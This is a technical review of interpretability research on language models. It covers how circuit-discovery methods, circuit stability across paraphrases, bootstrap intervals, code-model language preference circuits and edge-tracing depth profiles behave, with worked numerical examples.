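If a set of edges cuts every path from the prompt to the output, their conductance scores add up to the full change in the metric. The edges that cross from layer 5 or below to layer 6 or above therefore have the same total as the edges that cross at any other depth. Layers differ in how much of this total goes through their own components rather than past them on longer edges.

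Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit for each set and compared all six pairs of circuits, keeping templates separate. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's, or about equally. But both methods used 200 points along the path, and EAP-IG normally uses five. These results don't establish whether CEAP is also steadier with so few points, which matters in practice for large models.

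### The same question in other words

Circuits found with CEAP still depend on the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues used it to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, in various templates. In GPT-2 small, the prompts for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups by template. Circuits were similar within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits for indirect object identification also differed between templates.

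The list of templates suggests a possible reason for such groups. In prompts like "The teacher from the schools", the corrupted version changes the number of the first noun. Attention heads then have to carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the verb. In prompts like "The teachers that the parent", the corrupted version changes the number of the last noun, so the information is already at the end. The grammatical rule is the same, but the first kind of prompt requires an extra step, which could shift the depth profile.

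A circuit found on one of their prompts can transfer badly to another. One prompt begins "The senators like to watch television shows and", and another begins "The teachers the parent". The circuits for these two prompts have 712 and 754 edges, with an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones. With only the first prompt's circuit active, the model gave the wrong forms 22 points more than the right ones.

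These results seem to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found between paraphrases, probably because Méloux and colleagues average each circuit over a whole dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues compare circuits of single prompts. Two datasets can have similar averages even if the model handles the prompts within each one in quite different ways.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model with fewer connections would have to use the same circuit for every wording. They used models by Gao and colleagues (2025), who set most of the weights to zero during training to get smaller, more readable circuits. On a programming task where the model must close a quotation with the right mark, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the dense model closest to it in overall performance. Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rose as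 the number of weights fell, but so did overlap between different tasks.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in countless ways. This conclusion may be too strong. Low overlap shows that two wordings use different edges, but those edges could still carry out the same steps. Some tasks are also less sensitive to rewording than others.

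### Two mechanisms in one average

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports more graded results. It changes the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the Mary-and-John sentence. For each of 136 pairs of variants, it finds a circuit on one variant and measures that circuit's faithfulness on the other. It tests GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

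| Result | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions. Transfer was far less reliable for entity binding, in which the model reads, for example, that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and has to say what box D contains. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Edge overlap is a poor guide to such failures, since the medians were nearly identical, at 0.54 and 0.55.

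The usual workflow would average all these prompts and return one circuit. To test this, the study mixed entity binding and addition prompts in equal parts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, as high as the circuit found on addition alone. On entity binding it had a faithfulness of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on a dataset is therefore not evidence that the model uses a single mechanism for it.

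Averaging over two mechanisms can give a misleading picture of depth, not just an incomplete one. Suppose a 24-layer model uses components in layers 4 and 6 to answer questions worded in style A, and components in layers 18 and 20 to answer questions worded in style B. The columns give the attribution in each layer.

| Layer | Style A | Style B | Half A, half B | Three quarters A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
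| 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 18 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Centre of gravity | 4.8 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 8.4 |

With equal numbers of questions in both styles, the centre is layer 12, which the model uses for neither style. With a budget of two components, the circuit consists of layers 4 and 20, and it can't answer any question in either style if each mechanism needs both of its components. Raising the share of style A to three quarters moves the centre 3.6 layers earlier. Two researchers studying identical models would therefore find different centres if their datasets contained different shares of style A.

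As a remedy, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes sorting prompts before averaging. It lists the strongest edges that together account for 99% of each prompt's attribution, then clusters prompts with similar lists. On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The clusters also separated the variants in the seven pairs for which neither circuit transferred. Circuits built from these clusters clearly specialised in one variant in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups, so the method can uncover sharp differences but may miss gradual ones.

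### Faithfulness on a single prompt

Sample-wise variance looks alarming but may be mostly an effect of division. Wu and colleagues measure how far a circuit falls short of the model with

unfaithfulness = |1 − change in the circuit's metric / change in the full model's metric|

where each change is the difference between the clean and the corrupted prompt. If the full model's metric changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.40, the unfaithfulness is 0.2. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.05, it is 4, although the gap between circuit and model is smaller. For one prompt about subject–verb agreement, the score was 0.27 with 31 edges and climbed to around 80 as the circuit grew. Such extremes mostly occurred where the full model's metric barely changed. They persisted when each prompt had its own circuit, so a poor fit between the average circuit and an unusual prompt can't be the main cause.

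There is also a real difference between prompts in how concentrated the attribution is. When the full model's metric changes more, the scores of the strongest edges grow a lot and those of the weak edges only a little, which Wu and colleagues call selective contribution scaling. On prompts where the metric changes little, the attribution is therefore spread over more edges, and a circuit of fixed size captures less of it. Retraining that makes a model more confident might produce a more concentrated profile for this reason alone.

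The size of the change also determines how much a prompt counts in an average, because researchers normally add up raw scores. If the metric changed twice as much on style B as on style A, the scores for style B in the table above would be 8 and 12 instead of 4 and 6. With equal numbers of both styles, the centre would move from layer 12 to layer 14.4. Dividing each prompt's scores by their total would give all prompts equal weight, but it would amplify the noise on prompts where the model hardly distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

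### Averaging over paraphrases

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to remove the influence of wording before scoring anything. Their three-step method, spectral circuit analysis (SCA), needs the right and wrong answers but no corrupted prompts.

1. For each of 100 prompts per task, the researchers prepare five paraphrases, compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, and average the five gradients. Whatever is peculiar to one wording should partly cancel out.
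2. They treat the attention heads and the MLP block of each layer as separate groups. For each group, a singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for 95% of the variation among the 100 gradients.
3. A head scores highly if it has a large share in these directions and if the gradients in its group point in similar directions from prompt to prompt.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, SCA's ten highest-scoring heads all belong to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, as do EAP-IG's. Across six tasks, replacing the top-ranked heads with corrupted ones harmed performance about as quickly under SCA's ranking as under those of the EAP methods, and sometimes more quickly.

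That is evidence of accuracy without corrupted prompts, but the paper's central claim is about consistency. A comparison of distances between gradients is more relevant to that claim. The distance between paraphrases of one prompt, divided by the distance between different prompts, ranges from 0.13 for a simple form of subject–verb agreement to 0.81 for questions about coloured objects, and is 0.57 for indirect object identification. Paraphrases therefore have similar gradients on some tasks, but on coloured objects, rewording a question changes the gradient almost as much as asking a different question.

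A steadier average also doesn't establish that the model handles every wording in the same way. If the model uses different circuits for two wordings, as Wu and colleagues found, averaging the gradients blends those circuits, much like the half-and-half column in the table of styles. The average could be very stable without accurately describing the circuit for either wording.

Across 12 tasks in GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues classify nine heads as universal, all in layers 0 to 2. The heads specific to one task or one family of tasks are in layers 7 to 11. For example, the two main heads for Greater-Than are in layers 9 and 10. No heads in layers 3 to 6 are classified as either universal or specific. In a separate experiment, intervening on the universal heads improved performance on all 12 tasks.

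SCA's scores are less suitable for a depth profile because they don't reflect the size of the gradients. Each group's directions have unit length, so the total score divided among its heads depends on the number of directions and how consistent the gradients are. A layer with tiny gradients can therefore score as high as a layer with large ones. A centre of gravity computed from these scores would not mean the same thing as one computed from EAP-IG scores.

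### Different edges at the same depth

Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* test stability by measuring edge overlap and faithfulness, not depth. Zhang and colleagues report layers, but only for rankings that already pool the paraphrases. The low overlaps therefore don't show that depth profiles are equally unstable.

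Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small while varying the prompts, the scoring method and the selection rule at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and only a handful appeared in more than 80% of them. Three edges, each present in 61% to 65% of the circuits, run to the output from the MLP block, head 1 and head 10 in layer 8. Swapping one of these edges for another with the same score lowers the overlap between circuits but leaves the depth profile unchanged, although Méloux and colleagues don't use their results to show this.

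Two circuits can also have the same edges, and so an overlap of 1, but different centres. For example, if one has an attribution of 9 in layer 2 and 1 in layer 20, and the other has the reverse, their centres are at layers 3.8 and 18.2.

Anyone who has already run a bootstrap can check this with almost no extra computation by calculating the centre of gravity of each resampled circuit. A spread of half a layer with an edge overlap of 0.4 would mean that components at similar depths replace each other across resamples, while a spread of six layers would mean that the depth itself is uncertain.

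### What a bootstrap interval covers

A bootstrap interval, like those Kong and colleagues give for their centres, shows how much the average would vary if the researcher drew new prompts of the same kinds in the same proportions. It is the right measure for a narrow question about one pool of prompts.

The confidence interval for the average centre can be narrow even when no single prompt has a centre near that average. Take 500 prompts, half in style A with a centre at 4.8 and half in style B with a centre at 19.2. The average is 12 and the standard deviation between prompts is 7.2, so the standard error is 7.2/√500 = 0.32 and the interval runs from about 11.4 to 12.6. A histogram of the centres of single prompts would show the two groups.

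The interval also depends on which steps the researcher repeats for each bootstrap sample. Méloux and colleagues selected the edges anew each time. If the researcher selects the edges once and only recomputes their weights, the interval leaves out the uncertainty about which edges belong in the circuit.

An interval from resampling single prompts does not account for the variation between templates that new ones would bring. Suppose 500 prompts come from 15 templates, and the centre varies with a standard deviation of 3 layers between templates and 2 layers within each template. Resampling single prompts gives an interval of about ±0.3 layers, while resampling whole templates, with all their prompts, gives about ±1.5. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about the task in general, but even it assumes that the 15 templates are typical of how people phrase the task.

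The same goes for new corruptions. Every bootstrap sample is drawn from the original pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, so the contrast within each pair never changes. Méloux and colleagues varied it by adding random noise to the token embeddings instead of using a corrupted prompt. As they raised the noise strength in steps from 0.01 to 5, the selected edges changed, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2. Each noise strength tests something different about the model, so an interval computed for one does not apply to the others.

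A bootstrap can't draw prompts that the researcher removed beforehand, such as the Countdown problems that Dream solves and Qwen doesn't. Computing Dream's centre separately for those problems would show whether Dream relies on different layers to solve them.

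## Python preference in code models, searched with 12 and 40 components

A bootstrap over prompts keeps the other settings of a circuit search fixed, including the maximum number of components. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) varied this maximum in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* while looking for components that make code-writing models default to Python. Their search found a circuit that beat random sets of the same size in 1 of 15 combinations of model and language with a limit of 12 components, and in 6 of 15 with a limit of 40.

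*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on starting projects better suited to faster languages such as C++ or Rust, and Python was still the most-used language in 23 of 40 cases.

### Scoring the choice of language

Kumar and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B and 6.7B), Qwen2.5-Coder (7B and 14B), and an instruction-tuned version of each. The alternatives to Python were Rust, C# and PHP. They ran the search at both budgets only on the five base models, which gives 15 settings per budget.

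Each prompt shows a short function in one language and ends with a tag, a comment that names the same language. After the tag "language: rust" the next token should be "fn", which opens a Rust function, and after "language: python" it should be "def". The preference score is

Δ = probability of tokens that open target-language syntax − probability of tokens that open Python syntax

The score runs from −1 (certainly Python) to 1 (certainly the target language). CodeLlama-7B averaged 0.82 after a Rust tag and −0.69 after a Python tag. The separation is the difference between these two averages, which is 1.51 for this model. Across the base models, the mean separation was about 1.6.

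The separation is an odd measure of a Python default, because it would be 2 for a model that always obeyed the tag and 0 for a model that wrote Python whatever the tag named. A large separation is evidence that a model follows tags. The separation was 12% larger on average in the instruction-tuned models. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a stronger language preference, but better tag-following would explain it just as well.

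Kumar and colleagues also scored ten untagged prompts, such as "Write a function that adds two numbers." The scores leaned toward Python in 12 of 15 settings, and the three exceptions were all for PHP. They describe this effect as one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the separation. That holds for CodeLlama, which scored −0.01 against Rust, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored −0.39, more than 40% of its score after a Python tag. They didn't search for circuits on the untagged prompts, so their circuits only concern how a model responds to a tag and an example.

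### From a ranking to a circuit

The search treats attention heads and MLP blocks alike.

1. Apply mean ablation to each component separately on the target-language prompts, and rank the components by how far the score falls.
2. Keep the top k as candidates, where k is 12 or 40.
3. Copy the activations of all k candidates from the target-language run into the Python run, and measure how far the score moves toward the target language.
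4. Rank the candidates by the shift that each produces alone, and add them in that order until they reach 90% of the shift from step 3. These components form the circuit.
5. Compare the circuit's shift with the shifts from 30 random sets of the same size, using a t-test.

If none of the circuits were real, 15 tests at the usual 5% level would still give 0.75 false positives on average. Kumar and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. They call a circuit specific if it passes and its shift points toward the target language. This criterion differs from Li and Subramani's specificity gap.

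A fixed number of components is also a different share of each model, unlike the budgets of 1% to 30% that Li and Subramani used. Forty components make up about 10% of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B but 2% of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

### One circuit at k = 12, six at k = 40

CodeLlama-7B on Rust is the only setting with a specific circuit at both budgets. These are the six specific circuits at k = 40:

| Model and target | Circuit | Shift in score | Share of the separation |
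|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, Rust | MLP block in layer 9 | 0.066 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, C# | 39 of the 40 candidates | 0.612 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, C# | MLP blocks in layers 5 and 29 | 0.023 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, PHP | MLP blocks in layers 25 and 29 | 0.049 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, PHP | MLP blocks in layers 22 to 24, one head in layer 27 | 1.250 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, C# | MLP block in layer 12 | 0.018 | 1% |

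Four of the six circuits barely move the score, and another contains nearly every candidate component. Only the PHP circuit in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is small and has a large effect. Patching it raised the score after a Python tag from −0.91 to 0.50, so the model favoured PHP despite the tag. At k = 12, the search in the same setting found a circuit that shifted the score by −0.01.

The larger budget also changed the results of steering, which adds the average difference between the target-language and Python activations to each circuit component. In the base models, steering never made target syntax the most likely next token at k = 12, but it did in 6 of 15 settings at k = 40. Strong steering had side effects. With a coefficient of 4, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B produced 126 pieces of C# syntax on control prompts that should have produced none.

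Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) had more success in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* by adding one vector to the whole residual stream at a single layer. This substantially shifted what three models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote in response to prompts that named no language or library. The two results are compatible because one direction in the stream can control the language even if hundreds of components contribute to it.

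### What a cut at k leaves out

The ranking in step 1 ablates one component at a time, so it underrates components that matter only jointly. Measuring probabilities contributes to this problem. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the same rise in a logit can add 1 or 40 percentage points to a probability, depending on where the probability starts.

Suppose the only possible next tokens are "fn" and "def", and after a Rust tag the logit of "fn" is 6 higher than that of "def". Two components each contribute 3 to this difference. The table shows the score as we ablate each one.

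| Components ablated | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 0.995 |
| Either one | 3 | 0.905 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ablating either component of the pair alone lowers the score by 0.09, and ablating both lowers it by almost 1. If 12 other components each lower it by 0.1, a search with k = 12 discards the pair before testing the two together. A search with k = 40 could keep them. Ranking by logit difference would give each component in the pair half the credit.

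Even with logits, two components that can compensate for each other may both score below the cutoff. Testing every combination would avoid this, but Chen and colleagues note that it makes the search intractable. CodeLlama-7B, for example, has 1,056 components, which form 557,040 pairs and almost 196 million sets of three.

Step 4 has the opposite weakness, because patching candidates one at a time misses those that work only together. Chen and colleagues recommend running ablation and restoration searches separately and combining the results. Kumar and colleagues run the two in sequence, so a component has to score well in both.

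Ablation and patching can rank components differently even when the components act independently. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that, in a simplified additive model, removing a component changes the output by its whole contribution, while patching it changes the output by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts. For example, if component X contributes 5 after a Rust tag and 4 after a Python tag, and component Y contributes 1 and −1, then removal on the Rust prompt ranks X first (5 against 1) and patching ranks Y first (2 against 1).

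Mean ablation normally reduces this problem by keeping the part of a component's output that is constant across prompts. But Kumar and colleagues average each component over all token positions as well as all prompts, and insert that one average at every position. A component that does something important at the final token in every language can then rank highly. At least six of CodeLlama's top 12 components for Rust are MLP blocks in layers 0 to 9, yet the individual patching shifts of all the early candidates at k = 40 add up to only 0.06. Many of the 12 may therefore be general-purpose components.

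Raising k also changes the target in step 4, since the circuit has to reach 90% of what the full candidate set achieves. If the extra 28 candidates raise the total from −0.03 to 0.02, a single component from the original 12 can become enough. Kumar and colleagues' results don't separate the effect of changing the target from the effect of finding new components.

Other code studies have also used small fixed cut-offs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation* patched the five top-ranked attention heads for predicting "break" in Gemma 2 2B and recovered 25.4% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts. Readers can't tell from that figure alone whether the next five heads would add 2% or 50%. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing a range of budgets and reporting the results as a curve, although they tested only two.

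### Layer 9 and layer 29

The specific circuits include MLP blocks from layer 5 to layer 29, but these numbers come from models with between 28 and 48 layers, leaving aside the 39-component circuit. Converting them to relative depths changes the picture:

| Model | Last layer | Layers of the MLP blocks | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 31 | 9 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 47 | 12 | 0.26 |
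| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 27 | 22–24 | 0.81–0.89 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 31 | 5, 25 and 29 | 0.16, 0.81 and 0.94 |

Comparing layers by relative depth doesn't reveal a location that the circuits share across models. Layer 12 of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B is slightly earlier by this measure than layer 9 of CodeLlama, but the circuits fall into an early group and a late group, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B has components in both. The circuits are also for different target languages, so the table compares Rust in one model with PHP in another. Matching depths wouldn't show that the components do the same thing.

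Other methods place language processing elsewhere in the same models. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, looked for neurons that respond to grammatical constructs such as "for" loops, but not to the same keywords in comments or strings. The signal peaked at about layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, for both Python and Rust. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, found that CodeLlama-7B's neurons active mainly for one or two languages were concentrated in the bottom layers, while those exclusive to one language tended to be near the top. These depths don't contradict Kumar and colleagues' results, because recognising a loop, recognising a language and choosing the first keyword of a function are different tasks. But neither study supports layer 9 as the place where CodeLlama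 handles programming languages.

### Why ordinary code leaves nothing to localise

Kumar and colleagues repeated the k = 12 search on 128 pairs of parallel functions from XLCoST, a collection of naturally occurring programs in several languages. They tested C# and PHP in the five base models. The separation fell from about 1.6 to about 0.01 or less, and no setting had a specific circuit.

These prompts end wherever the code happens to end, and the next token could be a variable name or a number. The model puts almost no probability on "def" or its C# and PHP counterparts, so both scores are close to zero. CodeLlama scored 0.010 on the C# prompts and −0.002 on the matching Python ones. Replacing every activation in the Python run with its C# counterpart would therefore move the average score by only 0.012, which leaves little for a search to attribute to individual components.

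The result shows that the score depends on the prompts, but it doesn't show that the models have no language preference on ordinary code or that the preference is spread over many components. The new prompts changed the code, the tag and the scored position at once. Cutting the same XLCoST programs just before a function definition would make the comparison more informative by restoring the choice of keyword.

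### Templates, controls and backward circuits

The 64 tagged pairs come from only four templates, for functions that add, square, greet or test whether a number is even. If the 16 pairs from each template behave almost identically, the data contain about four independent observations, and a t-test that treats them as 64 underestimates the standard error by a factor of four. This could explain how a shift of 0.018 passed the test.

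Another weakness is that Kumar and colleagues describe the random sets as matched in size, but not in the mix of heads and MLP blocks. In CodeLlama, only 1 component in 33 is an MLP block, so 30 random sets of one component would contain about one MLP block in total. The layer-9 block may have passed only because MLP blocks tend to have larger effects than heads. The strong PHP circuit is harder to explain this way, but it should also be compared with random sets of three MLP blocks and one head.

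Some circuits passed the test with a shift in the wrong direction, making the model more confident in Python. Kumar and colleagues observe that all five such results come from searches that returned every candidate, and conclude that a backward shift indicates a failed search. The greedy procedure may largely guarantee this pattern because it adds the most helpful components first. If the full set has a negative effect, the running total can't approach that effect until the harmful components are added at the end. At k = 40, all four searches that returned every candidate had negative shifts, and the other 11 had positive ones.

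They explain the harm by saying that late-layer activations come from partway through a function in the target language, and so don't fit a prompt that has just reached a Python tag. But both prompts end with a tag. The explanation makes sense if they copied activations by position number, because the target-language example is usually longer and the last position of the Python prompt would line up with the middle of the other function. This mismatch would probably hurt late components most, since their outputs are closest to predicting the next token, and that alone would make the search favour early layers.

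The reported numbers are also inconsistent. CodeLlama's average score after a Python tag is −0.69, and the C# circuit at k = 40 reportedly shifts it by −0.43, which would make it −1.12, below the minimum of −1. For Rust, the one setting that passed at both budgets, the reported shift is 0.066, but patching at k = 40 moves the score only from −0.693 to −0.692. The test may have used only some of the prompts, or the two tables may describe different sets of components.

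The study is a preprint by four authors, who used a single random seed. An earlier version concluded that neither patching nor steering ever changed the language, but the authors revised that conclusion after widening their search. They have released the code, prompts and result files for all 55 runs, so other researchers can check how the authors aligned the activations and repeat the comparison with better-matched random sets.

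## Adding edges one at a time to a growing subgraph

Kumar and colleagues tested two circuit budgets, while Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, tested 26, from 0.001% to 80% of a model's edges. They measured how well a subgraph of each size reproduces ordinary next-token predictions on Wikipedia text, rather than performance on a chosen task, in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest subgraphs lay almost entirely in the final layers. Subgraphs with 0.1% of the edges lay mostly in the early half of the model, and larger ones included more and more late edges.

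### Scoring an edge by the size of its vector

Gradient attribution requires a corrupted prompt and a task metric, but there is no obvious choice of either for an ordinary encyclopedia sentence. Kervadec and colleagues avoid both by measuring only the size of the vector each edge adds.

They adapted this idea from information flow routes, a method that Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, introduced. In its graph, every node is the residual vector of one token at one depth, and every node is the sum of the vectors that arrive along its edges. Ferrando and Voita score an edge by how close its vector z is to the sum y:

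proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

Here ‖·‖ is the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. They divide each proximity by the total for the node, then trace the graph downward from the last token's final vector and keep every edge above a threshold. Kervadec and colleagues' method, s-Trace, uses a simpler score:

importance(e) = ‖v_e‖ / sum of the norms of all vectors into the same node

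The two scores treat opposing vectors differently. If a node's value is 10, the sum of 12 from the residual stream and −2 from an MLP block, the block gets a proximity of 0 but an s-Trace score of 2/14, or 0.14. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B adds vectors that point against the existing stream, while the second half tends to reinforce it. A proximity score would probably give the first half less credit than a size-based score like s-Trace would, which could change a depth profile.

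Both methods need only one forward pass to score the edges. Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 Mary-and-John prompts, while the patching search of Conmy and colleagues took 8 minutes.

The drawback is that these scores cover everything the model does with a prompt. On the Mary-and-John task, the routes in GPT-2 small contained the heads that patching had identified, but also several general-purpose heads. The general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. The choice of contrast prompt also mattered on Greater-Than. The heads that compare years became less important when the first year ended in 00, but stayed important when it ended in 01, the usual corruption for this task. After 01, the model still has to compare the years to avoid 00.

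### Growing the trace from the last token

Kervadec and colleagues call the subgraph a trace. They build it as follows:

1. Run the model once and score every edge.
2. Start at the last token's vector after the final layer, and list the edges into it.
3. Add the highest-scoring edge on the list to the trace, then list the edges into the node where that edge starts.
4. Repeat step 3 until the trace reaches its budget.
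5. Run the model again with all other edges set to zero, and compare its predictions with the original ones.

For a prompt of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, they count 5,022,103 edges. All but 9,303 are attention edges, each carrying information from one token to another through one head. No edge skips a layer, so a vector added in layer 2 reaches the output only if the trace also contains a path through all the layers above. A budget of 0.1% therefore means something different here than in Kong and colleagues' graph, where one edge can run from layer 2 straight to the output.

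This design explains why the smallest traces lie in the final layers. The shortest path from the top of a 32-layer model to the token embedding has 64 edges, two per layer. The inputs averaged 40 words, perhaps 50 tokens, which would give such a model's graph about 1.27 million edges. A trace with less than about 0.005% of those edges can't connect the prompt to the output, so its depth can't show where the model makes its prediction.

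The scoring rule also affects which types of edge the search adds first. An MLP edge shares its node with one residual edge, while an attention edge into the hundredth token shares its node with 3,199 other attention edges and a residual edge. If attention and the MLP block each account for a quarter of the total at their nodes, the MLP edge scores 0.25 and the average attention edge 0.00008. The search compares these scores directly, so it will usually add the MLP edge first.

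When Qwen3-14B-Base's traces contain 0.1% of the graph's edges, about 50% of those edges are attention edges, 30% are residual edges and 20% are MLP edges. Kervadec and colleagues see this as evidence that the model needs very few attention edges, but the scoring rule would produce some of this imbalance anyway. Part of the later rise in attention's share is also inevitable, because there aren't enough edges of the other kinds. In the 100-token example, at least 81% of the 50,221 edges in a 1% trace must be attention edges.

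### An early core and a long refinement

To compare a trace's predictions with the full model's, Kervadec and colleagues use the total variation distance:

error = ½ Σ |P(v) − P_trace(v)|, summed over all tokens v

The error is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. A second measure gives the smallest trace that recovers the top k% of the full model's probability mass. For k = 1, this means recovering the most likely token.

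| Share of all edges | What the trace recovers | Where its edges lie |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Very little | Almost all in the final layers |
| About 0.1% | The most likely token | 80% in the early half |
| About 1% | The top 40% to 60% of the probability mass | More in the later half |
| Above 1% | The rest, slowly | Increasingly late, and increasingly attention |

The depth figures are for Qwen3-14B-Base. Kervadec and colleagues call the traces at 0.1% the minimal core, the steep fall in error around it the construction phase, and everything above 1% the refinement phase. They place the boundaries where the error curve is a fifth as steep as at its steepest point, which gives averages of about 0.02% and 1.7%. Refinement adds many edges because, once a trace recovers the top 10% of the probability mass, each equal increase in k multiplies the number of edges by a roughly constant factor.

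The top-k measure is easier to satisfy when the model is confident. If one token has a probability of 0.7, that token alone makes up the top 60%, so a trace that recovers it meets the target for both k = 1 and k = 60.

Unrelated sentences have more similar cores than might be expected. In Qwen3-14B-Base, a fifth of the components account for 80% of the edges in the 0.1% traces, and the cores of two random inputs have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5. The core is therefore a poor guide to where a model does any particular task. Much of it may process English in general, like the general-purpose heads that Ferrando and Voita removed by subtraction.

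### How early and late can both be right

Suppose the full model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities in the first row. The second row shows the probabilities from a small trace of mostly early layers, and the third shows those from the same trace with many late edges added.

| | "house" | "car" | "city" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Early core | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
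| Core and late edges | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

All three rank "house" first, so a researcher who needs only the right top token can stop at the core and report that the model makes its prediction early. A researcher who requires an error of at most 0.05 must include the late edges, and will report a later layer profile for the same prompt and model.

The prompts can therefore also change the profile through the model's confidence. More uncertain predictions needed larger traces, although the correlation was modest, averaging 0.22 over the ten models. Predictions of frequent tokens needed smaller traces, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. A set of prompts with rare answers would therefore need more edges to reach the same error, and more of those edges would probably be in late layers.

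*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a similar order, in which early layers rank frequent words highest as statistical guesses and later layers turn these into tokens that fit the context. The two findings don't match exactly, because the early guesses change a great deal, while the minimal core already recovers the full model's first choice. However, a fifth of the core's edges lie in the later half of the layers, and these may be enough to correct the guess.

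Li and Subramani also found that their smallest EAP-IG circuits were mostly in early layers, but they counted components that affect the difference between two prompts, so their result does not directly confirm the core.

### Tests against random edges and by removal

Kervadec and colleagues compared their traces with random ones that also grow backward from the last token. A random choice of edges would be almost all attention edges, so the random search takes every available residual and MLP edge first. The s-Trace still had a lower error than the random traces at every size. This shows that the choice of edges matters, but not that the edges have to be early. A more direct test of depth would keep the same mix of edge types and draw more edges from the later half of the model.

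They also tested whether the model needs the trace by setting only the trace's attention and MLP edges to zero. Removing traces smaller than 0.01% had little effect, which is unsurprising because they contain few edges and the test never removes residual edges. Removing larger traces soon produced a very high error. This shows that the model needs the selected edges, but the paper doesn't describe a comparison with removing a random set of edges.

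### A growing stream shrinks late scores

Kervadec and colleagues call s-Trace depth-agnostic because the search may follow an edge in any layer. The formula could still favour early layers, since it divides each vector by a total that includes the residual stream, which tends to grow with depth. This is an inference, as the paper doesn't discuss the possibility.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a reason for the growth. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the cross terms cancel on average and the squared lengths add up to L, so the stream's length is about √L. Each new vector therefore makes up a smaller part of the total than the one before.

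Here is how this would affect a model with 25 layers, one token and one update per layer. The embedding and all the updates have length 1 and point in independent directions. (The L1 norm of random vectors grows in the same proportion as their length.)

| Layer | Length of the stream before the update | Score of the residual edge | Score of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
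| 8 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

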